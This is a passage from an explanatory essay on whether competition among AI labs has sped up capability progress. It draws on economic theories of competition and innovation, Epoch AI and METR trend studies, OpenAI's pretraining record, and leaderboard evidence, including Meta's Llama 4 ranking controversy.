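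Now suppose the four labs split the original lab's budget equally, with no new money. The result depends on returns to scale, meaning how a lab's chance of success changes with its budget. Let a lab with a fraction *s* of the original budget have a rate of 0.25 × *s*^*b*. If *b* is 1, returns are constant and half the budget gives half the rate. If *b* is below 1, small labs get more out of each dollar, and if it is above 1, large labs do. With a quarter of the budget each, the four labs have a combined rate of (1/4)^*b* and an average wait of 4^*b* years.

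| Arrangement | Combined rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One lab, one budget | 0.25 | 4 years |
| Four labs, four budgets | 1 | 1 year |
| Four labs sharing one budget, constant returns (*b* = 1) | 0.25 | 4 years |
| Four labs sharing one budget, rate grows with the square root (*b* = 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Four labs sharing one budget, rate grows with the power 1.5 (*b* = 1.5) | 0.125 | 8 years |

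If the total budget stays the same, having four labs instead of one can thus halve the wait or double it. Whether competition speeds up research depends on whether it attracts new resources and whether research goes better in one large lab or several smaller ones, neither of which can be inferred from the number of competitors alone.

New resources can outweigh fairly strong returns to scale. With *b* at 1.5, the four labs need about 59% more money in total than the single lab to match its average wait of 4 years, and anything beyond that makes them faster. But a single lab with four times the original budget would wait six months on average, while four competing labs splitting the same money would wait a year.

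The example also assumes that all extra spending buys more research. Labs compete for the same chips and few thousand researchers, so part of the extra spending only raises prices. If four times the money buys only twice the chips and staff, the average wait under constant returns is 2 years rather than 1. High prices encourage chip makers to expand and students to enter the field, but a new factory takes years to build.

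### Repeated work and shared ideas

If the four labs with full budgets all stop when one of them makes the breakthrough, they get there sooner than a single lab would without using more total effort. One lab working for an average of 4 years uses 4 lab-years, and so do four labs working for an average of 1 year. But AI labs don't stop, because a lab that loses the race still wants the same ability in its own model. If each of the four has to find it alone, they use an average of 16 lab-years between them, 12 of which go to repeating a discovery that another lab has already made.

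The rates add up only if the labs' chances of success are independent. If all four try the same method and it doesn't work, the first breakthrough comes little sooner than it would have with one lab. Arrow argued that variety matters most early in a line of research, when nobody can tell which approach is promising. Four labs may try more approaches than one would, but they can also all follow whichever approach worked most recently.

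Firms cannot keep all their knowledge from rivals. Using an invention reveals part of it, and people take what they know with them when they change jobs, as Arrow noted. These spillovers reduce duplicated work and let each lab build on what others have found. They also reduce what a lab can earn from its own discoveries, which was Schumpeter's worry. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, most studies find that firms' research brings others more benefit than it takes from rivals in profits, so companies do less research than would be best for society. Those studies cover industry in general, and AI may well be different.

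Competition gives labs a reason to limit spillovers. Arrow wrote that researchers would ideally choose each next step using everything anyone had learned so far, but companies that profit from their discoveries can't allow that. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a related choice, in which an AI developer decides how much documentation, how many tools and what rights to give a business that builds products on its model. More openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, but some of the same work makes it easier for the business to switch to a rival's model later.

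In Xu and colleagues' model, the developer is fully open when it expects to lose the customer anyway, and less open once keeping the customer is worth the effort. If customers learn enough about a particular AI model by using it, the developer can become partly open again. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying AI models fixed, so their results concern customers rather than research. By the same reasoning, though, a lab would still have a motive to keep its training methods secret, which may help explain why the largest labs now disclose so little about their models.

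Imitation can slow research or speed it up. A lab has less to gain from developing a new model if it expects rivals to copy it within a few months, but it needs a new one more urgently once rivals have matched its current model.

### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tried to combine these two forces in one theory. They proposed that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, so a graph of innovation against competition looks like an upside-down U.

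Aghion and colleagues imagined an economy in which every industry has two firms. In some industries the firms have equally good technology, and in the rest one firm is a single step ahead. In a simple example, the firm ahead earns 100 and the one behind earns nothing. Two matched firms that collude perfectly earn 50 each, so either would gain 50 by getting ahead. If they compete as hard as possible, they earn nothing, so either would gain 100. Tougher competition thus gives matched firms a stronger incentive to innovate, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect. The threatened monopolist described earlier also had a stronger incentive because its profits without the invention were lower.

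Tougher competition has the opposite effect on a firm that is behind, which does less research as competition grows. The firm earns nothing now, and catching up would earn it 50 if the two firms then colluded but nothing if they competed fiercely. Schumpeter's argument therefore applies to this firm, since its main reason to catch up under fierce competition is the chance of getting ahead later.

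The curve bends because competition also changes how many industries have evenly matched firms and how many have a leader and a laggard. When competition is weak, matched firms have little reason to innovate and firms that are behind have a good reason to catch up, so most industries end up with matched firms. A little more competition then speeds up research in most of the economy. When competition is fierce, one matched firm soon pulls ahead and the other makes little effort to catch up. Most industries then have a leader and a laggard, and more competition mainly discourages the laggards.

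To test this, Aghion and colleagues used data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994, which gave them 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year. They measured innovation by American patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by profit margins. An industry with an average margin of 5% after the cost of capital scores 0.95 for competition, and an industry with no such margin scores 1. Innovation peaked at a score of about 0.95, close to the middle of the sample.

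Profit margins are an awkward measure of competition, because a successful invention can raise them. The economists therefore also looked at changes in competition that came from government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and found a curve of the same shape. The curve was also steeper in industries where firms had similar technology, as the theory predicts.

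Later studies have found different patterns in other countries. *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship between the two among American manufacturers. Hashmi suggested that British firms might have been closer to each other in technology than American firms were, though differences in the data could also explain the result. In Spain, Pilar Beneito and two colleagues found a positive relationship and argued that firms at risk of going out of business innovate to survive.

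The British result also has critics. Juan Correa re-estimated the original model and found a break in 1982, the year the United States set up a new appeals court that hears patent cases. More competition went with more innovation before then, but the two had no clear relationship afterwards. He argued that the inverted U came from a flaw in the original study's statistical model. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, later analysed the same data with a different statistical model and put the probability of a rise followed by a fall at over 99%. This result assumes, as the original study did, that the curve has the same shape in every industry, from leather to communications. Gelman also doubted that patents and profit margins measure innovation and competition very well, and he didn't allow for a delay between a change in competition and the patents that follow.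 Aghion and colleagues had checked for such delays by averaging their data over five-year periods, and they still found the inverted U.

Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up "reasonably well", and that the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative. Griffith was one of the five economists who wrote the original study, so she is not a neutral judge, but the review does describe the contrary results. It also cites two studies of American competition policy that disagree. In one, innovation increased after the government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in the 1980s. In the other, companies in illegal cartels innovated more while the cartels were operating than after prosecutors ended them. The second study's explanation is that cartel profits helped to pay for research, which is close to Schumpeter's argument about money.

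### How well the theories fit frontier labs

Arrow's secure monopolist is a poor description of any frontier lab, because new companies can enter if they raise enough money. xAI, founded in 2023, had a leading model about two years later. Arrow classed a temporary monopoly that others can attack as closer to competition. The replacement effect is more relevant to a company with another business to protect. In 2022 Google earned most of its revenue from search advertising, which a good chatbot might displace, while OpenAI had no such business.

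The escape-competition effect seems to fit AI much better, because the leading labs are close together and most leads last only weeks. The rest of the theory by Aghion and colleagues fits less well. They assume a leader can never be more than one step ahead, because whenever the leader advances, the follower copies the leader's previous technology for free. A leader in their model therefore does no research. Leading AI labs clearly keep doing research, and their rivals need months and a great deal of computing power to catch up.

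No one can place AI companies on the British curve either. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 would give it a competition score of about 1.03, which is past the end of the scale, even before counting the cost of capital. But the loss partly reflects spending on computing for the future, so it doesn't show that customers pay no more than the cost of serving them.

Race models capture the uncertainty of research, but they usually assume one prize and one winner. In AI, a lab that finishes second still has something to sell. A single prize would be more realistic if the leading model helped its owner build the next one so much faster that nobody could catch up. Labs that expect this have a reason to race as if there were one prize, even if they are wrong.

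The models also leave out the data, code and experience that AI labs accumulate. In the models, a lab that has failed for three years is no closer to success than a new one. In reality, this accumulation gives established labs an advantage and makes the gain from adding a newcomer smaller than in the worked example.

*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models an AI developer that chooses how capable to make its system, where the energy needed rises at least in proportion to capability. In one version, doubling capability takes four times the energy. The developer then goes to the frontier if customers would pay at least four times as much for the doubled capability, but energy costs can make it stop earlier if they would pay less.

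Gui and Dai then add a second developer. Competition cuts profit margins, so each developer earns less from extra capability and pays more attention to energy costs. In a market of moderate size this can limit capability, but in a large enough market the margins still pay for frontier systems. The study is mainly about renewable energy and covers a single period, so it addresses how capable developers make their systems rather than how quickly they improve them. It does show how more competitors could weaken the incentive to build the next big model, even without copying.

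Returns to scale probably differ between the parts of a lab's work. A large training run is hard to divide. If four labs had split the computing that xAI used for Grok-3, each could have trained a model with about five times the training compute of GPT-4, but none could have trained Grok-3. Small experiments are much easier to divide, and together with other research they use most of a lab's research computing. Splitting them among several labs may do little harm or even help, provided the labs don't all run the same ones.

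The amount of money may matter more than how the labs divide it. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent more than twenty times as much on computing and infrastructure as in all of 2023. Much of the increase went to serving customers rather than research, and some of it to higher prices. Even so, the growth far exceeds the 59% increase that would cancel out fairly strong returns to scale in the example. If investors provided most of that money because of competition, then competition has probably made research faster, even with a lot of repeated work.

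## Has competition sped up the progress of AI capabilities?

AI models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before, at least in programming and mathematics. Competition among labs grew over the same period, but the labs also gained computing power and found a much better way to train models to solve hard problems. Nobody can rerun those years with a single lab, so the evidence on competition's effect is indirect.

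### How much faster

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and its time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

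Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its prediction error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this.

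On three of the four measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted better than a single line. Labs use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. On these measures, reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves that bend upward predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than of how it will continue.

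WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs haven't concentrated their training on that kind of work. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model automatically. Progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less.

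Epoch AI also checked that more frequent releases weren't making progress look faster. If a lab releases three small updates instead of one large one, a chart of releases has more points, but the final model is no better. So in one version of the analysis, Epoch AI drew a line between successive record scores and compared the curves day by day. This didn't change the overall results.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data to December 2025, found that the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year (90% range 6 to 11) before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year (13 to 18) afterwards. The date of the change is much less certain, with a range from March 2023 to August 2024. Reasoning models could still be the cause, even though OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, just after that range ends. The analysis required the two trend lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September would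 have pulled the estimated date earlier.

In an update with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A 20-point gain takes about 17 months at the faster rate and 40 months at the slower one. Epoch AI also found that the best score had risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, with no clear second acceleration.

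The size of the speed-up depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the ECI with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. METR's time horizon is measured in hours instead of index points, and Epoch AI found that progress on it accelerated by 40% in October 2024, less than on the ECI. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the ECI, and its staff took part, but a lab has little obvious reason to prefer one date for the acceleration over another.

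Progress at Anthropic may have sped up again. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This estimate includes unreleased models. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

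METR's result is compatible with steady progress at the frontier, because a company that is behind can improve faster than the frontier while it catches up. On the ECI, Anthropic's best model was about three points behind OpenAI's in September 2025 and slightly ahead by June 2026.

### Causes that overlap

Growth in training compute is the most obvious explanation for the improvement in AI. The compute used in the largest known training runs grew about fivefold a year between GPT-4 and Grok-3. Steady growth in compute can produce steady progress, but compute alone can explain an acceleration only if its growth also sped up or each additional operation became more useful.

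Reasoning models got more performance from each computing operation. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could match the overall performance of GPT-4.5, its largest model of early 2025, at about a tenth of the training cost. In Epoch's rough example, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, while the newer methods needed only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. Developing those methods also took many experiments, so the total cost of research may not have fallen.

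These gains fit the timing of the 2024 acceleration better than competition does, because rivalry increased gradually over several years. But competition may have helped produce them. A lab that can't outspend its rivals on chips has a strong reason to look for a cheaper method, and the labs paid for many experiments with money from investors who hoped to own the winning lab.

Revenue adds to that money. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. He argues that this revenue keeps the cycle of bigger machines and better models going. A single company without rivals could also sustain this cycle by reinvesting its profits, but competition adds the fear of falling behind, which can persuade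 a company and its investors to spend before the profits arrive.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR roughly estimates that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from using AI in research. If the pace has doubled, everything else accounts for an increase of only about 20%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

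The 80% figure is very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers little weight because employees had put little thought into them and because a speedup for one person isn't the same as a speedup for the whole company. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

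Outsiders can't check much of this, because competition gives companies a reason to keep the evidence private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, called the exact causes of the speed-up "commercially sensitive" and said they could show others how to go faster.

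The use of AI in research also can't be fully separated from competition as an explanation for faster progress. An AI company has a reason to automate its research even without rivals, because researchers are expensive. But it could do so in 2026 only because earlier models were good enough, and years of competitive investment had paid for those models. If competition led to those models being built sooner, it also let companies automate research sooner.

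Governments have also tried to speed up AI, partly because of rivalry between the United States and China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies, which probably slowed them down but also gave them a reason to use chips more efficiently. Governments spend much less on AI than the labs do, so public spending is unlikely to explain much of the acceleration directly. The rivalry is also partly commercial, since Chinese labs sell to some of the same customers as American ones.

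### OpenAI's record of pretraining

In a November 2026 post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how well the company's models had learned from pretraining since GPT-3.5. The measure is a useful test case because it covers one stage of training at one company, over several years in which competition became much tougher.

The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct next token, so lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing important results on open problems in mathematics about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, a model would get these scores by giving every correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

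According to thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, the company's pretraining scores changed very little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, apart from the much larger GPT-4.5. They improved quickly from GPT-5.3 on. Competition alone doesn't explain this pattern well. OpenAI had plenty of reason to improve during the flat period, when Anthropic and Google caught up with it, xAI entered the market and DeepSeek released R1.

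A shortage of chips explains more of the flat period. OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, according to an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article by the news site Transformer. Pretraining GPT-5 with a hundred times as much computing power as GPT-4 would have used about half of those chips for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments, and reasoning offered similar gains with much less computing power.

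Competition may even have held pretraining back. Transformer argues that OpenAI could have waited another year for a much larger GPT-5 but was under intense pressure to release something better by the summer of 2025. It therefore released a strong reasoning model that had used less pretraining than GPT-4.5. If Transformer is right, competition changed how OpenAI improved its models, and pretraining scores don't measure most of that improvement, because reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its log-perplexity.

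OpenAI credits the rapid improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller degree to automation. It had to plan much of that investment well before the models appeared, because data centers take time to build. If OpenAI ordered more chips in response to rivals' progress in 2023 or 2024, the effect might show up in its models only in 2026, and comparing competition and progress within the same year would miss it.

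OpenAI's explanation differs from METR's finding that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. The two companies may have worked differently, but the measures also differ. Anthropic's index covers whole models, including later training, where AI may help more. OpenAI was also proposing industry-wide limits based on log-perplexity when it published its figures, and it had an interest in showing that the measure tracks important advances.

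The series also has technical problems. OpenAI measured the scores on its own internal code, so they may not reflect how well the models learned other subjects. Thezvi suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which would matter because longer tokens are harder to predict. The researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the scores. The lowest possible score is also unknown, since no model can predict everything a programmer will write. Near that minimum, even a large improvement in a model would lower the score only slightly.

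Microsoft soon reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to the score of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft used the same tokenizer and test data, so the comparison is unusually direct. The result suggests that a second company can reach a similar level within months, although Microsoft is not a typical rival because it has long had rights to OpenAI's technology.

### Where the main ideas came from

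Researchers, many of them at companies, developed most of the main ideas behind today's models before there was much of a market for chatbots. In 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its central operation, called attention, lets the network weigh every part of a text when it processes each word. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had developed an earlier form of attention for machine translation at the University of Montreal in 2014.

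The Google team was also working on translation, where it did have competitors. A few weeks before the transformer paper, Facebook researchers had published a translation system that they said was faster and more accurate than Google's. In their paper, Google's researchers reported better results than Facebook's. So competition may have encouraged the transformer's development, but mostly competition between research groups that published their methods. Google published the transformer's design for anyone to read, including the people who would build ChatGPT.

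Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, which now compete, developed training from human feedback together. In 2017, they asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot. They trained a network to predict which clip people would prefer, then rewarded the robot for behavior that the network rated highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI was still a non-profit, and the researchers wanted to make AI systems pursue goals that are hard to write down.

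OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, before it applied this method to language models on a large scale. Customers often found that the model continued their instructions instead of following them. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained from human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, even though the new model had less than a hundredth as many parameters. The research began before there was a market for it, but customers gave OpenAI a good reason to turn it into something useful.

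Chain-of-thought reasoning has a similar history. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solved more problems when the examples in the prompt included the intermediate steps. OpenAI later developed a reinforcement learning method that taught models to produce much longer chains of reasoning, and released o1 in 2024. Wei, who had moved to OpenAI, worked on o1. OpenAI kept most of the training method secret, but DeepSeek described its own version in detail when it released R1, four months after OpenAI first previewed o1.

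Efficient attention came partly from universities. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention, which does the same calculation in small blocks that fit in a chip's fastest memory. The chip still makes the same number of comparisons but spends much less time moving data.

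A later kind of efficient attention is one of the better examples of an idea that came out of a competitive market. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model that stored a compressed record of the earlier text. DeepSeek said this record took up 93% less memory than its previous model's. It charged so little for the new model that several larger Chinese companies cut their prices within weeks. But most of DeepSeek's money came from its founder's hedge fund, so it was under less pressure to please investors than most of its rivals.

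This history is the best argument that competition wasn't necessary for the breakthroughs. But it is biased toward older ideas, because people need several years to recognize which ideas mattered, and labs published more when they had less to lose. A list of breakthroughs written in 2032 might include ideas that OpenAI or Anthropic is keeping secret now. Competition also appears to have mattered more for turning ideas into reliable products. Google had published the transformer and chain-of-thought reasoning, but OpenAI released the first widely used chatbot and the first reasoning model.

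### Before and after a rival arrives

To measure the effect of competition on AI progress, a researcher would need a case where competition changed for reasons unrelated to that progress. Otherwise, progress could be causing the competition, since new companies enter when a technology starts to look promising. The researcher would also need a comparison group, such as similar labs that faced no new rival. Epoch AI and METR don't attempt this in their trend studies.

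Epoch AI's capability scores (ECI) allow a rough comparison of progress before and after OpenAI had a close rival. GPT-4 had no equal for almost a year after its release in March 2023. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the best score had risen by only 0.3 points. Over the next ten months the best score rose by 16 points, reaching that of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI seems to have made little progress while it had no close rival and moved quickly once it had one. This is probably the strongest evidence from the capability data that competition matters.

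OpenAI's research continued during that year, though. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5, but the next month it published work on rewarding a model for each correct step in a mathematical solution, which was close to its later work on reasoning. The models that OpenAI released in the spring of 2024 were probably well under way before Claude 3 Opus appeared. The lack of a rival may have affected what OpenAI released more than what it could build. The scores for early 2023 and 2024 are also uncertain by several points, so the true gain may have been larger.

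By contrast, progress did not speed up after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, although R1 shocked investors more than Claude 3 Opus had. The best ECI score rose at about 11 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, a little slower than the longer trend. Perhaps the American labs were already competing as hard as they could, or perhaps their response took more than seven months to show.

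Better comparisons may be possible between areas of AI. A researcher could compare the rate of progress in speech, image generation and programming before and after a second strong company entered each area. Because companies choose to enter areas where they expect rapid progress, the researcher would still need to find cases where a company entered for other reasons, such as a court ruling or a sudden change in export rules.

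Economists have tried to solve the same problem for computer chips. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon built a model of the market for personal computer processors, fitted it to data from 1993 to 2004, and used it to simulate the market without AMD, Intel's main rival. They estimated that processor quality would have improved about 4% faster, although customers would have paid more. Computer owners keep their processors for years, so even a monopolist has to offer better ones to get them to buy again.

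That reason is weaker in AI, where most customers subscribe monthly or pay for what they use. A monopolist would keep collecting that money even if it didn't improve its model. If the rest of Goettler and Gordon's reasoning applied to AI, a lab with no competitors would have less incentive to improve its model than Intel had to improve its processors, and competition would be more likely to speed up progress. Their result also depends on their assumptions about how firms plan ahead, so it may not apply to other industries.

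### How far behind a single lab might be

Google's behavior is the best reason to think that a dominant company would have moved more slowly. Google had the transformer, ample money and more computing power than almost anyone, and it had built a chatbot well before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT became popular, Google merged its two main AI laboratories and within a year released the first Gemini model. It later set several records on the ECI. Google might have done all this eventually without competition, but it earned so much from search that it had little reason to hurry.

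However, the cost of the largest training runs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, long before ChatGPT, so the race to sell chatbots didn't start that growth.

Each tenfold increase in AI spending takes much more money than the last. A company with a good research budget can go from $1 million to $10 million, but going from $100 million to $1 billion requires investors who expect a very large market. Competition may have kept spending growing at this rate for longer than a single company would have.

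If competition doubled the computing power available for the largest training runs at every point in time, and training compute grows fivefold a year, a world without competition would reach each level of compute about five months later (log 2 ÷ log 5 = 0.43 years). With a tenfold increase, the delay would be about 17 months. In both cases, training compute would grow just as fast without competition. The delay would keep growing only if competition made investment grow faster year after year.

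The calculation leaves out new ideas, which might come sooner if more labs run experiments or later if labs keep their results secret. It also leaves out AI's help with research. If that help keeps growing, being a year behind could mean a larger gap in capability than it does now, because the leader would be improving faster.

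## Which research does competition encourage, and which does it discourage?

Competition affects what labs work on as well as how fast they work. Every lab must divide its chips and researchers among programming, mathematics, writing and many other skills, and the best division depends partly on what its rivals' models can already do. Rivalry could lead the labs to build much the same model or to specialize in different skills.

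### How a lab divides its budget

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat this choice as a game. Each lab decides how much to invest in each capability. Users then compare the labs' models in pairs, and the more capable model is more likely to win. With two labs, A and B, lab A tries to maximize

Σ *w*ₖ σ(*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ) − *c*(*x*)

Here *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the two labs' levels in capability *k*, and *w*ₖ is how much that capability counts. The function σ turns the difference between the levels into A's chance of winning, and *c*(*x*) is the cost of A's total investment *x*.

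The result depends on how well each lab turns money into capability. If two labs are equally good at improving each skill, the game has an equilibrium in which they build identical models and neither could do better by changing only its own plan. Labs that are nearly alike build nearly identical models, as long as a small change in one lab's plan doesn't set off large changes in the others'. For the theory to hold, returns must also diminish quickly enough as a lab invests more. Otherwise the labs may keep overtaking each other without ever settling on a plan.

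Labs can specialize if they are good at different things. In one of the study's examples, two skills (say, programming and writing) count equally. Lab A gets four times as much as lab B from the same investment in programming, and B has the same advantage in writing. In equilibrium, A invests only in programming and B only in writing. Each wins two-thirds of the comparisons in its own specialty and a third in the other. Another dollar spent on writing would raise A's win rate only half as much as another dollar spent on programming, so A has no reason to invest in writing.

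Each lab then wins half of all comparisons, as it would if neither had invested anything. Neither gains on the other, as often happens in an arms race, but users get better models.

Very different labs can also end up with similar models. In another example, one skill counts for 65% of the ranking. The two labs invest in completely different kinds of work, but each gets nearly all of its capability in that skill. Customers or the people who run a ranking can therefore influence what labs research by deciding how much each skill counts.

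### What happened in the rankings

Raman and colleagues looked for these patterns on LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 100-point advantage means winning about 64% of the time. The data cover 422 models from 59 organizations from March 2024 to September 2026. The study uses eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

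The best models' ratings have become much closer. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. Some of this could reflect a longer list, because the 50th-best of 300 models is likely to be closer to the top than the 50th-best of 100. But the number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. Ratings can also converge because visitors find it harder to tell two good answers apart, even if one model is still much better at difficult work.

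Labs improved most where they were behind. For every 10 points by which a lab trailed its best rival in a category, its next top model gained about 4.8 points more in that category. This estimate comes from 106 cases, across 12 labs, in which a new model became its lab's top-rated one. Chance could produce a similar pattern, since unlucky votes can make a model look weak and its successor look improved. Raman and colleagues corrected for this and found that it explained only a small part of the effect.

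It is unclear whether that finding shows labs responding to their rivals. In a further test, the study separated the weakness of a lab's old model from the strength of its best rival, and found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a stronger new model. The estimate is imprecise, so a small response is possible. Even a lab without competitors might improve its weakest skills first, because they are the easiest to improve.

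The labs still have distinct strengths. On average, two labs' strengths and weaknesses were about as similar as if the study had shuffled the results among labs at random. In 29 of 104 combinations of lab and category, the lab was above its expected score in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Anthropic's models, for example, consistently did worse in English than their overall strength would suggest. These differences grew at first but have since shrunk, so the labs' models may yet become more similar.

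Customers are also using a wider range of models. Raman and colleagues examined OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. They counted the "effective number" of labs in use, which gives less weight to labs with little traffic, so two labs with 80% and 20% of the traffic count as about 1.5 labs. This number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Developers may have been looking for different strengths or for lower prices.

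The study can't show that competition or rankings caused any of this. Models and competition developed together, and labs would also have become more alike if they had learned the same techniques or hired each other's staff. The study's theory describes one way rivalry could produce these patterns.

### Skills that sell

Competition most clearly rewards research on programming, because businesses pay a great deal for models that program well and labs can use those models themselves. But even a lab without competitors would probably have started with programming, because a computer can check code automatically.

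Competition probably discourages research on skills that are harder to measure. This may partly explain why Epoch AI found an acceleration in programming and mathematics but none on the unusual problems of WeirdML.

The labs' relative strengths fit their businesses only loosely. On LMArena, OpenAI and Anthropic do relatively well at following instructions and handling long requests, which matter in office work. Google and Meta, which have huge consumer services, do relatively well at creative writing and long conversations but relatively badly at coding and mathematics. OpenAI's strengths differ from theirs even though it also has a huge consumer service.

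Being behind can change a company's priorities quickly. A person quoted by Fortune (2026) said that when something at Google significantly underperforms, the company usually does a big reorganization to move computing power and priorities toward fixing it. That helps a lab catch up in a skill it already sells, but it can take chips away from research that has no product yet.

### Working on the score

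Labs can also put effort into a ranking without making a more useful model. The best-known case is Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta advertised second place on LMArena for its Maverick model, but that rank was earned by an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that people could not download. According to The Decoder, the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the public version, it came 32nd.

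In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer, and it promised to update its rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. Meta had labeled the entry "experimental", and the rules did not forbid customized models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumor that Meta had trained the models on test questions, calling it "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

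Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported in January 2026. He was leaving on bad terms to start his own company, so he was not a neutral witness. But his account doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can choose a different version for each test without training any of them on the questions. The high ranking did Meta little good, since developers soon tried the public model and many were disappointed.

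The month Meta released Llama 4, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one entry. The paper examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that LMArena let some labs test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested as many as 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores favors lucky scores. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed the size of this effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the boost would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that any lab could test as many versions as capacity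 allowed, and that helping labs find their best model was good.

LMArena is probably right that luck alone can't keep a model near the top for long. But Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that its first response had skipped the more interesting problem, which is that labs could still use dozens of private tests to learn what voters like without the public seeing the rejected versions' scores.

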